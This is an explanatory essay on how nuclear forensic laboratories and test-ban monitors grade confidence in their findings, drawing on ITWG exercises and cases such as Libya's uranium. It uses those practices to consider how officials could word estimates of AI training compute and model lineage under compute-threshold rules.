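# Graded confidence in nuclear attribution and its use in reporting on the origin and training compute of AI models

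## Background: what is measured, reported and decided

Nuclear attribution means identifying the source of nuclear material, or the party responsible for a nuclear explosion, by combining technical findings with intelligence and investigation. The evidence is usually partial. An analyst may have a few grams of seized powder, some gas from an air sampler or a tremor on a seismometer, and has to tell a government what the evidence shows and how certain it is. Laboratories therefore grade how closely two samples match, and intelligence analysts state how likely a judgment is to be true and, separately, how good the evidence for it is. Governments now want similar statements about how much computation a developer used to train an AI model and whether the developer built it on someone else's model. Outsiders can often only estimate the answers, and officials then have to act on the wording of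 those estimates.

### Who reports on nuclear material and explosions

Nuclear forensic laboratories examine material that police or border guards have seized. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Nuclear Forensics in Support of Investigations*, dates the field to the mid-1990s, when reports of smuggled material increased and investigators needed to know how, when and where it was made. Between 1993 and 2013, states reported 2,477 confirmed incidents to the agency's trafficking database. Of these, 424 involved unauthorized possession or related crimes, and 16 of those involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can be used in a bomb.

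The investigating authority asks questions, and the laboratory answers with a finding. To reach it, the laboratory measures the sample (characterization) and compares it with known materials and processes (interpretation). A finding does not establish who was responsible. *Nuclear Forensics* (Chichester, 2024), a set of slides from Idaho National Laboratory, uses a definition from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which says that forensics combined with police and intelligence data "can suggest or exclude the origin" of material and so contributes to attribution.

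The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), based in Vienna, is building a worldwide network to check compliance with a 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions. According to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90 percent of these already operate. Of the stations, 170 are seismic, 80 sample the air for radioactivity, and the rest detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

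The CTBTO has no formal authority to confirm a nuclear test until the treaty enters into force, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. The treaty still needs ratification by nine states, including Russia, which ratified it in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. For now, the CTBTO sends its member states the time, place, depth and magnitude of a suspicious event, and they decide whether it was a nuclear test. The CTBTO's pages are slightly inconsistent on this point. *Frequently Asked Questions* describes experts in Vienna determining whether events are "of nuclear origin", while *Radionuclide monitoring* reserves that assessment for the member states. The second account fits the legal position better.

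Intelligence agencies work for a single government and can go further than the CTBTO. In the United States, any public statement may come from a different office than the one that takes the measurements. The Air Force Technical Applications Center runs more than 3,600 sensors and, according to the 16th Air Force's *Air Force Technical Applications Center*, is the only federal organization whose mission is to detect foreign nuclear explosions and report the technical data to national decision makers. Its history goes back to 1949, when a sampler on a modified B-29 bomber flying between Alaska and Japan picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test, years before experts had expected one. After North Korea's first test, the *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2006) reported that air samples contained radioactive debris, which "confirms that North Korea conducted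 an underground nuclear explosion". The CTBTO could not have issued this statement, which goes directly from the sample to the responsible state.

### What isotopes, debris and tremors reveal

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most readily. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to around 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors and around 90 percent for a weapon. A laboratory that measures this share can therefore learn a lot about what the material could be used for, regardless of who made it. Dissolving the uranium or converting it into another compound barely changes the share.

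Radioactive decay can also show when uranium was last purified. Uranium contains a small amount of uranium-234, which decays into thorium-230 at a known rate. Purification removes the thorium, so if it was thorough, any thorium-230 in a sample has built up since then, and the ratio of thorium-230 to uranium-234 gives the date.

None of this guarantees an answer about origin. Chichester describes an exercise in which forensic laboratories from 19 countries and one multinational organization examined two samples of uranium oxide pellets. A French laboratory had made both batches for the exercise from the same source materials but by different physical processes. Isotopic measurements could not establish whether the samples belonged together. Physical structure and trace impurities distinguished them well enough to identify the production facility in the exercise's imaginary scenario. Isotopes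 had been decisive in earlier exercises, so which measurement is useful depends on the case and the question.

Comparison also requires reference data, so the IAEA encourages states to keep a national library describing the material they make, use or store. They can then judge whether a seized sample is "consistent with" that material, meaning that the evidence does not exclude a match. This does not establish that the sample came from that material, because other sources might fit equally well.

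An explosion leaves different evidence. Fission splits heavy atoms into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. After a test in the open air, these fission products attach to dust and travel on the wind, and a radionuclide station collects them on a filter that its operators change every day. A deep underground test may release no particles. Xenon then offers the best chance of detection, because this gas hardly reacts with anything and can rise through cracks in the rock.

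According to the Federation of American Scientists in *US Says North Korean Test Was Nuclear*, analysts can learn much more from a leak of particles, including something about the bomb's design, than from a slow seep of gas. Xenon-133, one such gas, has a half-life of about five days, so only about a sixteenth of it remains after twenty days. It can also come from a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Liu, Kunkle and colleagues note in *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening* that most unusual xenon readings come from nuclear facilities. They screen for explosions by tracking how the ratios between xenon isotopes change over time.

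Finding no xenon is weak evidence that no nuclear test took place. The CTBTO's *New noble gas system installed Vienna* reports xenon traces after the North Korean tests of 2006 and 2013 but none after the 2009 test. Every method has a detection limit, the smallest signal it can reliably identify. This limit can be very low in a laboratory, and Chichester puts it at a few million atoms of plutonium for one technique. But even a very sensitive method cannot detect xenon that stays underground.

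Seismic waves travel much faster than moving air, and stations around the world register them within about ten minutes. Compressional waves travel faster than shear waves, so the gap between the two arrivals gives the distance to the source. At typical speeds in the Earth's crust of 6 and 3.5 kilometres per second, a gap of ten seconds means the event was about 84 kilometres away. Readings from several stations give the location, and surface waves help to determine depth and magnitude, as the CTBTO's *Seismic monitoring* explains. The pattern of waves also helps to tell explosions from earthquakes, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction while an earthquake slides it along a fault.

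The waves from an explosion cannot reliably show whether it was nuclear, according to the CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*. A large enough chemical blast also shakes the ground. To establish that an explosion was nuclear, analysts need radioactive remains. Who was responsible is a separate question, and sometimes an easy one to answer. An explosion deep under a state's own test site has an obvious suspect, whereas uranium found in a smuggler's car may have passed through many hands.

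### Weights, training compute and legal thresholds

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. Some developers release the weights, so anyone can download, run, examine and further train the model. Others keep the weights private, so outsiders can only send the model questions and study its answers.

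Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25 FLOP. The developer can record the total, but outsiders have to estimate it, for example from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

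Legislators use compute because they want to identify the most powerful models before anything goes wrong, and capability is hard to define in a statute. Compute is a single number that a developer can forecast before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as an imperfect tool, but one of the best available for identifying potentially high-risk models and triggering further scrutiny.

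The EU and California use training compute differently in their rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and may argue that the model should not be classified this way. The Commission then decides. A California law signed in September 2025 covers models above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

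These thresholds become outdated quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, lists Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. In late November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, saying it could burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff.

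Compute is also an uncertain guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a counterpart that OpenAI had given extra training in reasoning and more time to work on each answer. With a small amount of additional compute, o1-high scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. A correct finding about a model's compute can therefore leave open how dangerous the model is.

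Verification would matter more under international agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that rival states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check on each other. They outline six separate ways of checking, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs, but add that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested. They also concede that showing a model used fewer than X operations would not show that X was the right limit.

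The other question, whether a model derives from another, matters to regulators, companies and governments. A developer can continue training released weights, which makes the new model a descendant of the old one (its lineage), or train a fresh model on another model's outputs, which is distillation. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate that figure and the original is in the EU's highest-risk class, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For distilled models, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*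 (2025) reports that the original's compute counts too, so a small model that took little compute to train can fall under the rules because of the model it was distilled from. A company may also suspect a rival of copying its work, and a government may want to know whether a foreign laboratory developed its models independently.

### One finding, two readings

In a hypothetical case, a government's technical office studies a newly released model and estimates that its training took between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP. In its summary, the office tells ministers that the model "may exceed the threshold".

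One minister takes the summary as proof and prepares to announce that the developer has broken the law. Another takes it to mean that the experts do not know, and files it. The word "may" allows both readings because it is true whether the chance is 5 percent or 95 percent. The estimate itself is more informative. It ranges from half the threshold to double the threshold, which appears to imply a roughly even chance that the threshold was crossed. That is far too high a chance to ignore, but far too low to support an accusation. The summary also omits what the estimate was based on. The first minister also wrongly assumes that crossing the threshold is an offence, when under a rule like the EU's it creates a duty to notify.

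### Where the comparison is weak

Nuclear practice can help with the wording of such a summary but not with the science behind it, which differs greatly between the two fields.

The physics of isotopes is well understood. An isotope's half-life is the same in every laboratory, and the person who made the material cannot change it. Laboratories can check their instruments against reference materials of known composition and test themselves in exercises where the organizers know the answer. Researchers know much less about the traces that training leaves in a model. They can train their own models with known histories and look for patterns, but it is uncertain how far those patterns will hold for a model that a different company trained on different data.

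A model's developer can also tamper with the traces. In a typical model the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so the developer can reorder them, along with the weights that connect them, to produce a file that looks quite different but gives the same answers. An analyst who knows about this method can check for it. Further training is harder to undo because it changes the values of the weights. Nuclear states also conceal evidence, for instance by burying a test deep enough to contain the debris, but they cannot change how fast fission products decay.

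Compute is the harder of the two to assess. A nuclear explosion produces fission products, which are direct evidence that it was nuclear. The operations in a training run leave no such residue for an analyst to count, and two runs can produce files of exactly the same size even if one used ten times as much compute as the other. An explosion is also either nuclear or not, whereas a compute threshold is a point on a continuous scale. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 may be almost indistinguishable except in their legal status.

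## How a nuclear laboratory grades its findings

Nuclear laboratories also have a rule for deciding which side of a legal limit a sample falls on, and a separate set of grades for describing how closely two samples match. Both depend on measurements with some uncertainty, so a laboratory first has to show that its measurements are sound.

### Confidence in measurements and interpretation

Under the IAEA's 2015 guide to nuclear forensics, confidence in an analysis depends on the laboratory having validated methods, certified reference materials, and staff who have demonstrated that they can do the work. Validated methods are those that suit the material and can measure the property in question. The IAEA's *Publications advanced search* lists no later edition of the guide.

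In a 2014 exercise, the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG), an informal association of government scientists, police and regulators, sent three samples of low-enriched uranium to 16 laboratories. *Gamma spectrometry in the ITWG CMX-4 exercise* (Lakosi, Zsigrai and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of measuring enrichment. Gamma spectrometry identifies isotopes by the radiation they emit and leaves the sample intact. Mass spectrometry sorts atoms by mass and is more precise, but usually consumes some of the material.

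All the laboratories that used gamma spectrometry correctly identified the uranium as low-enriched, but some of their exact figures were poor. One laboratory analysed the same powder with two computer programs and got 1.93 ± 0.14 percent uranium-235 from one and 3.03 ± 0.18 percent from the other. The average from mass spectrometry was 2.88 percent, far outside the first program's range. Lakosi and colleagues suspect that this program relied on a wrong assumption about the sample's composition. Its margin of error evidently did not cover that possibility, which is why a laboratory has to validate its methods as well as report a margin.

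The IAEA asks laboratories to support their interpretations by stating the uncertainty in each measurement and in their comparisons with known types of material, and by considering alternative explanations, which takes the most judgment.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had to make that judgment in an earlier ITWG exercise, Round Robin 3, when it examined two small pieces of highly enriched uranium metal. *Final Report* (Kristo, Bibby and colleagues, 2010) describes how the laboratory dated the metal's last purification with three pairs of isotopes, each serving as a separate clock. For Sample A, the clocks gave ages of 6.9 years, 34 years and about 4 years.

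Measurement error could not explain such a gap, since the first two figures had margins of only 0.04 and 0.4 years, and a second technique confirmed the first figure. Kristo and colleagues therefore questioned the assumption behind all three clocks, that someone removed every decay product at a single moment and that nothing has separated the isotopes since. They found evidence that the metal was a mixture of two batches. Casting can also make decay products collect at the top of the molten uranium. The researchers advised caution about any age obtained from uranium metal, however precise the measurement.

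### Reports after a day, a week and two months

Investigators and ministers want answers long before the analysis is complete. The IAEA guide adopts a timetable from the ITWG, with reports 24 hours, one week and two months after the sample reaches the laboratory. On the first day, staff can weigh, measure and photograph the sample and analyse it by gamma spectrometry. By the end of the first week they can add electron microscopy and mass spectrometry, and slower analyses follow over the two months. Many tests destroy part of the sample, so the laboratory has to plan their order before it starts.

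A later report can revise earlier measurements as well as add new ones. *Celestial Skónis* (Schwantes, 2022) describes the ITWG's sixth Collaborative Materials Exercise (CMX-6), in which 22 laboratories took part. After one week, gamma spectrometry still measured several uranium and plutonium isotopes better than mass spectrometry did. By two months, mass spectrometry was the most accurate method for most isotope ratios.

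A preliminary summary should give the main findings, the assumptions behind them, the confidence level of each finding and any alternative explanation that is still credible. The final report should also identify all the data the laboratory used and explain its reasoning. The laboratory has to list any data that conflict with its conclusion and explain why it discounted them or gave other evidence more weight.

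The Livermore work shows why conflicting data belong in the report. The two pieces of metal looked like slices of a ring, a common shape for storing highly enriched uranium. Livermore's staff calculated the ring's size from the slices, and it did not match a standard storage casting from Y-12, a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The isotope ratios, however, suggested a blend of American material. Garrett, Mayer and colleagues report in *The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG)* that a US government facility in Oak Ridge had supplied the uranium. An investigator who relied only on the shape might have ruled out Oak Ridge.

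The IAEA guide calls for laboratories to attach confidence levels to their findings but does not define the levels. For preliminary reports, it adds only that a method of expressing confidence should "ideally" be in place. As a result, two laboratories could both follow the guide and mean different things by "high confidence".

### The ITWG's grades

The ITWG's guideline on graded comparison fills part of this gap with five grades for comparing two samples: conclusively similar, suggestively similar, inconclusive, suggestively dissimilar and conclusively dissimilar. The laboratory grades each characteristic separately and then combines the grades, because a single measurement is rarely enough to identify a material. Livermore used a provisional version of the guideline in 2010. Garrett and colleagues describe ITWG guidelines as general rather than prescriptive, so laboratories have some freedom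 in how they apply them.

Under the ITWG rule for legal limits, a result is "conclusive positive above" a limit if it exceeds the limit by more than the expanded uncertainty at k=3. The expanded uncertainty is the standard uncertainty, roughly the typical size of a measurement's error, multiplied by a factor called k. If errors follow a bell curve, a margin of k=2 on either side covers about 95 percent of them and k=3 covers about 99.7 percent.

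In the Livermore exercise, an imaginary country called Texmex prohibited the transport of more than 1 gram of uranium enriched above 1 percent. The samples weighed 5.06 and 5.62 grams and were enriched to 92.98 and 91.51 percent uranium-235. The expanded uncertainties on the enrichment were about 0.01 percentage points, so both samples were far over both limits.

Suppose a laboratory measures enrichment of 1.10 percent, closer to the 1 percent limit, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 percentage points. The expanded uncertainty is three times that, or 0.15 points, so only a result above 1.15 percent would count as conclusive. The sample misses the top grade even though it is probably over the limit, but the same strictness makes false accusations rare. If the true enrichment were exactly 1 percent, a measurement would pass the test only about once in 740 attempts. The same arithmetic works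 for any limit on a measured quantity, including training compute, if someone can estimate the uncertainty.

The laboratory compares two samples by expressing the difference between them in standard deviations, or sigmas. Kristo and colleagues do not state the cut-offs between grades, but their table of results shows roughly what they were.

| Difference in sigmas | Grade in the Livermore results |
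|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Conclusively similar |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Suggestively similar |
| 3.5 and above | Conclusively dissimilar |

No characteristic fell between 2.5 and 3.5 sigmas, and none was graded "inconclusive" or "suggestively dissimilar". If the scale depends only on sigmas, both grades must fall within that range. The ITWG may have changed the cut-offs since then.

Livermore's sigmas appear to be the difference between the samples divided by the sum of their standard uncertainties. On the most precise clock, for example, the ages were 6.861 and 6.041 years, with standard uncertainties of 0.0205 and 0.018. Dividing the difference of 0.820 by the sum of 0.0385 gives 21, the figure in the table. Statisticians would normally combine independent uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the square root, which would give 30 sigma.

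Livermore's method therefore makes differences look smaller. When the two uncertainties are equal, 2.5 sigmas on its scale is about 3.5 on the usual one. Fewer than 1 in 2,000 pairs of measurements of identical material would differ by that much, yet Livermore would still grade them "suggestively similar", which would mislead someone who saw only the words.

### Two pieces of metal and 46 characteristics

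Livermore compared its two samples on 46 characteristics. Of these, 22 were conclusively dissimilar, 10 were suggestively similar and 14 were conclusively similar. With 24 similar and 22 dissimilar, the overall grade was "inconclusive". Yet the same report concludes that the two samples came from different source materials.

Kristo and colleagues explain the conflict by asking separately whether the samples came from the same source material and whether they were made by a similar process. Isotopes and age should count for more for the first question, and the structure of the metal and its trace elements should count for more for the second. The pieces had similar shapes and microscopic inclusions, but their uranium and plutonium isotopes clearly differed. The guideline allowed the laboratory to weight the characteristics, but the simple count treated them equally, so a number written on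 both pieces with a marker pen counted as much as the uranium-235 content.

A third question was where the samples had been since they were made. Traces of organic chemicals on the two surfaces matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the pieces may have shared packaging or storage conditions. That could help the police connect two seizures, but it would not show that the uranium came from one batch.

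Counting also overstates the evidence when characteristics depend on each other. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 made up nearly all of the uranium in these samples, so a sample with a larger share of one must have a smaller share of the other. The count treated them as two separate signs of dissimilarity. Mass and width are also related, because a wider piece is usually heavier.

The grades also don't separate how precisely a laboratory can measure a property from how much that property matters. The largest difference in the table, 2,778 sigmas, was in mass. Livermore's scales could easily distinguish 5.06 grams from 5.62, but the weight of a cut piece of metal is almost no help in determining where the metal came from.

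Imprecision can also cause the opposite mistake, in which different samples are graded as similar. One of the clocks gave ages of 3.7 ± 2.6 and 3.0 ± 1.6 years, a difference of only 0.3 sigmas, so the samples received the top grade for similarity, "conclusively similar". The more precise thorium clock showed a difference of 21 sigmas. The first clock was too imprecise to tell the samples apart, so "inconclusive" would have been a better description.

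Patrick Grant of Livermore's Forensic Science Center tried a different method, which measures the overall distance between the samples. For each characteristic, Grant divided the difference by the measurement uncertainty and squared the result, then added up the squares. Grant did this for three sets of 11, 15 and 6 measurements, and each gave a similarity of 0 percent.

The distance method differs from a count mainly in squaring each difference, which gives large differences far more influence. Of the 15 trace elements in Livermore's table, 11 were conclusively or suggestively similar, so a count would favour similarity. Using the sigmas in the table, those 11 add only about 10 to the sum of squares, while rhenium alone, which differed by 36 sigmas, adds 1,296. If the samples had been identical, the sum for all 15 elements would normally be no more than about 15.

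The choice between source and process therefore does not fully explain the disagreement. Livermore treated trace elements as evidence about the process, and the distance method found no similarity in them either. The distance method is better for testing whether two samples are the same material throughout, because a single large, reliable difference is enough to rule that out. It is less useful for finding partial resemblances, such as those from a shared workshop.

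The distance method can also count related measurements twice. To avoid this, Grant left out the decay products used for dating. The trace elements may also have been related, since several could have come from the same steel, but Grant had no defensible rule for deciding which to drop and kept all those above background. This hardly affects the answer when the differences are as large as 36 sigmas, but it could when they are smaller.

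Even a grade of "conclusively dissimilar" could easily have misled the police into thinking that the seizures were unrelated, when the same supplier might have been behind both. The isotope ratios suggested that both pieces were blends of the same two materials, American uranium enriched to about 93 percent and to 70 percent. Sample A appeared to contain about 1 percent of the less enriched material and Sample B about 5.7 percent. Kristo and colleagues thought that both samples probably came from a large nuclear weapons state. Separate grades for source material and manufacturing process would have been more useful than a single "inconclusive".

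### Two pellets with identical isotopes

The ITWG's fifth exercise, CMX-5, in 2017, posed the opposite problem. Its samples were the French-made pellets described in the background section, which matched in their isotopes but not in their manufacture. In the scenario, border officers found one pellet in a courier's van, and a radiation alarm led to the other in a load of scrap metal driven by the van driver's brother. The organizers asked the 19 participating laboratories to report their comparisons with the graded framework.

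The manufacturer had blended enriched powder, at 4.5 percent uranium-235, with depleted powder, at 0.3 percent, to make pellets of about 1 percent. The blend was even in pellet A, but the two powders remained in separate patches in pellet B. A laboratory that dissolved a large enough piece of each pellet would get the same result for both, while one that examined individual particles would see the difference.

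The laboratories used more than 30 techniques between them. Taylor, Higginson and colleagues (2019) report in *State of practice and emerging application of analytical techniques* which ones could tell the pellets apart.

| Evidence of a difference | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | Isotopes in single particles | About 1 percent uranium-235 throughout A; in B, about 90 percent of particles at 0.3 percent and the rest near 4.5 percent |
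| Conclusive | Autoradiography, which maps radioactivity across a surface | Enriched patches in B, none visible in A |
| Conclusive | Electron diffraction, which maps crystal grains | Similar average grain size, slightly wider range in B |
| Conclusive | Hardness of individual grains | 6.24 ± 0.32 gigapascals in A, 5.79 ± 0.34 in B |
| Suggestive | Electron microscope images | A looked more solid and polished; B had more cracks |
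| Suggestive | Trace elements in the bulk material | Slightly less iron, nickel and several other metals in B |
| None | Isotopes in the bulk material | No distinguishable difference |
| None | Age dating | Very similar ages, as expected from shared source materials |
| None | X-ray diffraction | Both pellets were uranium dioxide |

The four methods in the "conclusive" group vary in how convincing they are. The particle results are very strong, because the enriched particles in pellet B had about fifteen times as much uranium-235 as the depleted ones. The results also match what the manufacturer did. The hardness results, which came from one laboratory, are much weaker. The two ranges overlap, and Livermore's calculation would put the difference at 0.7 sigmas if the margins are standard uncertainties, or 1.4 if they are expanded uncertainties. Either figure would count as "suggestively similar"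 on the 2010 cut-offs. The grain sizes are not obviously conclusive either, since most laboratories found similar averages.

Taylor and colleagues classify the conclusive methods as emerging technologies, and most laboratories did not use them. Only six or seven laboratories analysed the isotopes in single particles. Most would have had to rely on the suggestive evidence and on simple measurements. The simple measurements were surprisingly useful, as all seventeen laboratories that measured the pellets noticed that the dimensions differed.

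Aluminium was not useful for comparing the pellets, however precisely an instrument could measure it. It should have helped, because the manufacturer had added alumina, an aluminium compound, to the blend, but the laboratories' aluminium results were inconsistent. Some laboratories had trouble dissolving the samples completely, so the differences may have come from their preparation of the samples.

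The organizers also supplied results from an imaginary swipe of equipment in a warehouse. The isotopes in both pellets were consistent with the swipe, so they could not show which pellet, if either, was connected to the warehouse. The trace elements fitted pellet B better. A laboratory that told investigators only that pellet A was "consistent with" the swipe would have been correct, but the investigators would not have learned that pellet B fitted as well or better.

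### What later exercises reveal about the grades

CMX-6 shows how the evidence needed depends on the question. Laboratories compared samples of depleted uranium metal with each other and with an imaginary library of declared materials. Schwantes reports that they could conclude that two of the samples were linked without the most precise isotope measurements, but needed those measurements to confirm "with high confidence" that the samples were consistent with the library. Laboratories can therefore give a firm answer to one question early and leave the other open until the final report.

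The same timetable is still in use. In CMX-8, the latest and largest exercise, which ended in May 2026, 27 laboratories again reported after 24 hours, one week and two months, according to PNNL (2026), the US laboratory that helps to run the series. The looser wording is also still in use. LANL's *What happened when a mock nuclear security crime met its match* (2026) describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory found uranium silicide in aluminium with traces of titanium, and calls the material "consistent with specific types of nuclear fuel". This is more informative than a bare "consistent with" because it narrows down the type of material, but it gives no grade and does not indicate what else might fit.

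These accounts of CMX-6 and CMX-8 mostly cover techniques and organization. They do not report how often laboratories used each grade or how often the grades were right. Garrett and colleagues explain that the ITWG keeps exercise results anonymous so that nobody can use them to rank laboratories. Anonymity probably encourages laboratories to take part and may make them more willing to discuss mistakes.

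The ITWG could publish combined error rates without breaking anonymity. The organizers choose the materials and often know their history in detail, so they could check how many "conclusive" grades were correct across all the laboratories. The sigmas are no substitute for an error rate, because they measure the gap between two results and leave out bad assumptions, faulty preparation and mistakes in choosing what to compare. They also don't give a likelihood ratio, which would compare how probable the evidence is under two competing explanations. Without an error rate, a minister who reads "conclusively dissimilar" cannot know whether laboratories get such results wrong once in ten cases or once in a thousand.

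## Describing the material versus naming who is responsible

Even a laboratory with a known error rate could only describe a sample. A government also wants to know who made the material, who sold or lost it, and whether anyone broke the law, and no instrument can measure any of these.

### Four kinds of statement

Mayer and Glaser (2015), in the handbook chapter *Nuclear Forensics*, use uranium to show how the statements differ. An analyst measures a sample and reports that 0.7 percent of its uranium is uranium-235, a measurement that another competent laboratory should be able to reproduce. The analyst then compares the impurities with those in known ores and finds them "consistent with natural uranium mined from sandstone deposits". This is an interpretation that depends on reference data, and it does not identify a single country because several have such deposits. Attribution means reconstructing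 where the material came from, how it travelled and perhaps who handled it, which takes police work and intelligence as well as laboratory findings.

Judging that someone broke a rule also requires an applicable law or treaty. A licensed mill may legally own natural uranium while a courier carrying the same uranium commits a crime.

| Statement | Example | What it requires | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|---|
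| Measurement | 0.7 percent of the uranium is uranium-235 | A validated method | The laboratory |
| Interpretation | The impurities are consistent with ore from a sandstone deposit | Reference data on known ores | The laboratory |
| Attribution | The uranium came from a particular mine, and an employee sold it | Laboratory findings, police evidence and intelligence | Investigators or a government body with access to all of these |
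| Judgment that a rule was broken | The sale violated export law | An attribution and a law or treaty | A court, or the body that the treaty names |

Fedchenko (2015), in *The New Nuclear Forensics*, likewise treats interpretation as a laboratory's end product. If a sample contains 0.37 percent uranium-236, for example, the laboratory can conclude that the uranium has most likely been inside a reactor, and traces of plutonium would support this. How much proof is enough depends on the decision. An American criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Policymakers often have to act quickly on incomplete information and may accept less, so an attribution too weak for a conviction could still justify a diplomatic warning.

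The IAEA's early inspections in North Korea show that deciding whether a rule was broken is a separate step from describing the material and naming who is responsible. Inspectors took samples between May 1992 and February 1993. North Korea had declared that its separated plutonium and the waste came from the same batch of irradiated material, but the agency concluded that they did not. This indicated that North Korea had recovered more plutonium than it had admitted. Attribution was easy because the samples came from North Korea's own facilities. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2011), the agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states, decided on 1 April 1993 to report North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

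### Detailed findings and unsolved cases

A laboratory can learn a great deal about a sample while the case remains unsolved. In August 1994, police at Munich airport arrested a passenger from Moscow whose suitcase held 363 grams of plutonium. Mayer and Glaser report that 87 percent of it was plutonium-239, close to weapon grade, and that it was produced at the end of 1979, give or take six months. The isotopes were consistent with the Russian RBMK reactor type and ruled out Western light-water reactors. But the case involved people in Germany, Russia and Spain, and investigators never fully resolved it. The disputed role of Germany's foreign intelligence service led to a two-year government inquiry.

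In 1999, border officers in Bulgaria found 10 grams of highly enriched uranium in a car. After nine months of analysis, scientists knew that it was reprocessed reactor fuel whose uranium-235 content had fallen from an original 90 percent to 72 percent. They still could not establish where it was made or where its lawful owner lost control of it.

An analyst can interpret some properties of a sample without any outside data. Mayer and Glaser call these predictive signatures. The sample's age is one, because it follows from the rate of radioactive decay. Comparative signatures, such as the pattern of impurities, mean little until an analyst can compare them with those of known material. Naming a country usually depends on comparative signatures, so it also depends on whose material is in the reference collection.

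### Who combines the evidence in the United States

A working group set up by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the American Physical Society (2008) pointed out that American scientists during the Cold War mostly analysed explosions whose source they already knew. Tracing material from an unknown source depends much more on samples and data from other countries.

American laboratories now send their results to the Attribution Assessment Group, which combines them with intelligence and police evidence. The group then gives its assessment to national security leaders, who decide what to do. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) acknowledges that police and intelligence work may matter as much as the laboratory results, or more, in determining who is responsible. A mistake could do great harm,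 and the National Academies list preventing retaliation against the wrong country among the possible uses of nuclear forensics.

This arrangement keeps a laboratory from having to name a culprit from isotopes alone. It does not make the attribution independent, because the group belongs to the government that may retaliate. As a partial remedy, the 2008 working group proposed a panel of scientists and current or former senior officials, modelled on the Bethe Panel, which had advised the government on foreign nuclear tests. The panel would tell leaders what was known, how confidently, and what was still unknown, and would explain any disagreements between agencies. Leaders would be waiting for answers while the panel worked, since the working group expected forensic results to arrive over days to months after an explosion.

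### Who judges under the test-ban treaty

Under Part I of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna processes the monitoring data, but member states make the final judgment on the nature of any event.

An American laboratory could report that debris came from a nuclear explosion and leave others to say whose it was. The data centre cannot judge the nature of an event, so it cannot report even that an event was a nuclear explosion. It does interpret its measurements to some extent. It screens out events consistent with natural causes or non-nuclear human activity, and it scores how well each event meets the screening criteria.

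The rule has a political advantage because the organization's members include states that might one day be suspects. However, it can disadvantage a state with few seismologists or radiochemists, which may have to rely on another government to interpret the data even though it receives the same data as the United States or Russia.

### The uranium in Libya

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. It told the IAEA that it had imported three cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed into enrichment plants. Two small cylinders had arrived in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. All three came through the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. In 2004, an IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that the agency had "uncorroborated information" but no "proof" that North Korea may have supplied Libya with nuclear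 material.

American officials sounded much surer the following February. The New York Times, in *Tests Said to Tie Deal on Uranium to North Korea* (2005), reported that months of testing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had ruled out Pakistan and other suspect countries. It quoted one unnamed official as saying that "with a certainty of 90 percent or better, this stuff's from North Korea." Officials cautioned that the United States had no known sample of North Korean uranium, so analysts had worked by eliminating other sources. Two other officials were less sure, telling The Washington Times (2005) that North Korea was not 100 percent confirmed as the source.

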